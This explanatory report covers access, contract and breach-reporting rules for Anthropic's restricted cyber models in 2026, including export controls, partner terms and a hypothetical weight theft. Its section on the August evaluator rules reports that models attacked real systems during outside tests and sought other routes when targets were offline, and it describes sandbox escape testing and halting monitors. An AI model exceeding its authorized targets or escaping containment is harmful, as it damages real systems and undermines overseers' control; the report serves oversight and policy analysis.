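On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to ban all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why such a ban could apply to someone working in California.

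The ban covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It probably had no quick way to separate its users by nationality, since it could not tell each employee's citizenship from an American company's account. Taken literally, the ban would also have stopped foreign engineers at Anthropic and its hosts from using the models at work. It is unclear whether the government intended that.

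Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order and that the models returned on 1 July.

The June order, as Bloomberg Government describes it, restricted who could use the models, whereas the January 2025 rule would have restricted where the weights could go. Anthropic could comply without removing the weights from any host's machines, so the order did nothing to prevent theft.

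Partners had little protection against the shutdown. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard contract for business customers, allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits. They also exclude any liability for the consequences. A partner could negotiate better terms, but Anthropic could hardly promise to keep providing a service that the government had prohibited.

### Early access for the US government

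A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare. But OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare considers these measures together to be a licensing system in practice.

The framework's security terms are not public. The Information reported in early November that the administration would not disclose details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore don't know who in the government may use a model, how long their access lasts, or whether an agency must tell the developer about a breach.

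They also don't know whether agencies send requests to the developer's machines or receive a copy of the weights. If agencies receive copies, the government becomes a custodian of each participating company's newest model up to a month before release, when a spy would gain the most from stealing it.

### What partners agree to

Under Anthropic's standard contract, a customer is responsible for all activity under its account. It must "promptly notify" Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised the account, but the contract sets no specific deadline. The customer may not resell access without approval, train a competing model on Claude's answers, or help anyone else do so. It must also cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and how it uses the service.

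Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* add that restricted programmes may come with extra terms, which applicants see and must accept before they get access. Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms that sell its models. A partner that loses data because of a fault in Amazon's Bedrock would therefore have to bring any claim against Amazon.

The published description of Glasswing covers its purpose, prices and routes of access. Anthropic expects partners to share information and best practices "to the extent they’re able". The description contains no security requirements for partners and no deadline for reporting a breach.

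Glasswing had other terms, one of which Anthropic later relaxed. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported in May that the company would now let users share information about threats with others who might be exposed. The earlier restriction limited how many people knew about an unpatched flaw, but it could also have left other users of the same software unaware of the danger.

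The Cyber Verification Program is much more open about its rules. Anthropic requires organizations to confirm that they have the following controls.

| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity at login | Any kind until 15 December 2026, then a kind that resists fake login pages | A kind that resists fake login pages | A kind that resists fake login pages |
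| API keys on Anthropic's own platform | Must expire within seven days, and banned from 15 December | Switched off | Switched off |
| Company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing traffic, background checks | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

The restrictions on API keys are probably the most useful. A seven-day limit would have shortened the contractors' access to Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with a system in which a program proves its identity and receives a short-lived login each time it runs. This leaves no permanent key to copy into a chat.

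If an organization with Red Team or Specialized Access exceeds its number of approved users on Anthropic's platform, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it removes someone. Administrators count towards the limit, and the organization can add only people from the team named in its application.

The other controls depend more on trust, because applicants attest to them. Anthropic does ask in-house attack-testing teams for some evidence, such as a recognized security certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Such evidence shows that the company has a security programme, but not that every tester uses a company laptop. The published rules do not mention inspections.

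Existing Glasswing members may also be exempt from the new rules for a while, because Anthropic lets them keep their old security requirements for the models they were already using. Members who have had Mythos longest could therefore still be using older versions under weaker requirements than new members face.

A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate approval. Its own staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may not send it requests or see its raw answers. The firm must also make six security commitments, name a responsible company officer and accept the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum.

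Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities to another use and whether a government could compel an applicant to give that government access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These checks make sense for a partner that only sends requests, and they would matter even more for one that held the weights.

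### The August rules for outside evaluators

After models attacked real systems during outside tests in the summer, Anthropic wrote rules for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. In August, it called them best practices and asked evaluators to commit to them. In a later assessment of the incidents, it described them as "requirements that third-party partners must meet".

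The rules follow the course of a test:

1. The evaluator builds a sealed environment whose only outside connection leads to the model's API, and keeps the API key outside it.
2. Under close supervision, the model itself tries to escape, ideally inside a second sealed environment. It has to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. The evaluator checks that the task can be solved, because models often look for another way when their target is offline.
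4. The instructions state which targets and actions the model is allowed.
5. A monitor watches the test and stops it if the model breaks those limits.

The evaluator must also check the isolation before every evaluation. The instructions must forbid the model from using the internet, rather than only state that it has no connection. In the summer's incidents, the model had been told it was offline, and that false statement may have made it more likely to treat real systems as simulated.

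Evaluations that need internet access require a separate arrangement with Anthropic. The rules do not apply to customers using models with their safeguards on, such as Fable 5. Anthropic promised related practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, but the Cyber Verification Program's published requirements mainly cover who is admitted rather than how an agent should behave during an authorized attack.

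The August rules require the monitor to alert a person but set no deadline for the evaluator to tell Anthropic. The rules cover models that act outside their limits, so they do little about an evaluator's employee who copies a key or deliberately misuses the model.

| Relationship | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing members on old terms | Purpose, price and routes of access | Security requirements, breach deadlines and liability |
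| Cyber Verification Program members | Login rules, user limits and permitted work | Extra terms that applicants accept |
| Firms serving clients | Who may operate the model and what clients receive | The full addendum |
| Evaluators | The August rules | Individual contracts and any breach deadlines |
| Cloud hosts | Some general security controls | Breach deadlines, inspection rights and liability for lost weights |

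### A shared key and a copied file

Suppose that on Monday, 1 February 2027, a bank in Glasswing learns that its contractor shared an API key with a friend, who has been using Mythos 5 for two weeks. Suppose also that a cloud company learns the same day that one of its engineers copied the weights of Mythos 5.2 from a datacentre in Ireland. Both companies tell Anthropic that day, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

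The bank's key might still work because the bank uses an older model under its old terms. The current rules for Specialized Access would have blocked the key on Anthropic's own platform.

| Who tells whom | Shared API key | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| The bank or host tells Anthropic | Promptly, if the standard contract applies | Depends on a secret contract |
| Anthropic tells California | No duty | No duty unless someone is hurt |
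| Anthropic tells New York | No duty | No duty unless someone is hurt |
| Anthropic tells the EU's AI Office | No duty unless the friend's use causes serious harm or a serious breach | By 6 February, if the Code covers ordinary theft |
| The host tells European authorities | Not involved | Early warning by 2 February, if the incident is significant |
| Anthropic tells its other partners | No duty in the published terms | No duty in the published terms |

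The last row is a serious omission, because none of these texts gives partners a right to be told that the model has been stolen. If someone stole Mythos 5.2, every hospital and power company would want to speed up its repairs. Even without such a right, Anthropic would have good reasons to warn them, and the US government might ask it to.

The American deadlines are also hard to apply if someone is hurt later. Suppose a person dies in June because a thief used the stolen weights to attack a hospital. The theft would then count as a critical safety incident, and Anthropic would have 15 days from discovering it to tell California. But Anthropic can't see how a thief uses stolen weights, so it might never learn that the attack involved Mythos, in which case the 15 days would never begin.

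Liability for the shared key is clearer, at least between Anthropic and the bank. The standard contract makes the bank responsible for its account, but it excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and limits other damages to the fees the bank paid in the previous twelve months. Glasswing members received free credits, which probably don't count as fees paid, so a bank that relied on them might owe Anthropic almost nothing.

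The limit does not apply if another company sues Anthropic over prohibited use by the bank or its users. The bank must then defend Anthropic and pay any damages. But the contract defines users as the bank's customers and end users, and a contractor's friend with a borrowed key does not clearly fit that definition, so the bank and Anthropic could each argue that the other should pay.

If the leak was Anthropic's fault, the customer's position could be even worse. The standard terms limit Anthropic's liability for a preview service to $1,000 or the previous year's fees, whichever is less. That limit probably applied to Mythos Preview unless partners negotiated better terms.

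The engineer who copied the weights could face prosecution for stealing trade secrets, as Linwei Ding did. Whether the cloud company owes Anthropic anything depends on their contract. Even a generous limit on liability might be far below the cost of training the model.

California could penalize Anthropic if the theft showed that the company had not followed its published framework. But the theft would not necessarily be a violation if the framework excluded theft by insiders with lasting access to the machines and that exclusion covered a host's engineers.

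The hospital has no contract with Anthropic or the cloud company. Its lawyers would have to persuade a court that one of those companies owed the hospital a duty of care, and then prove that the attacker used the stolen copy rather than another capable model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not settle either point.
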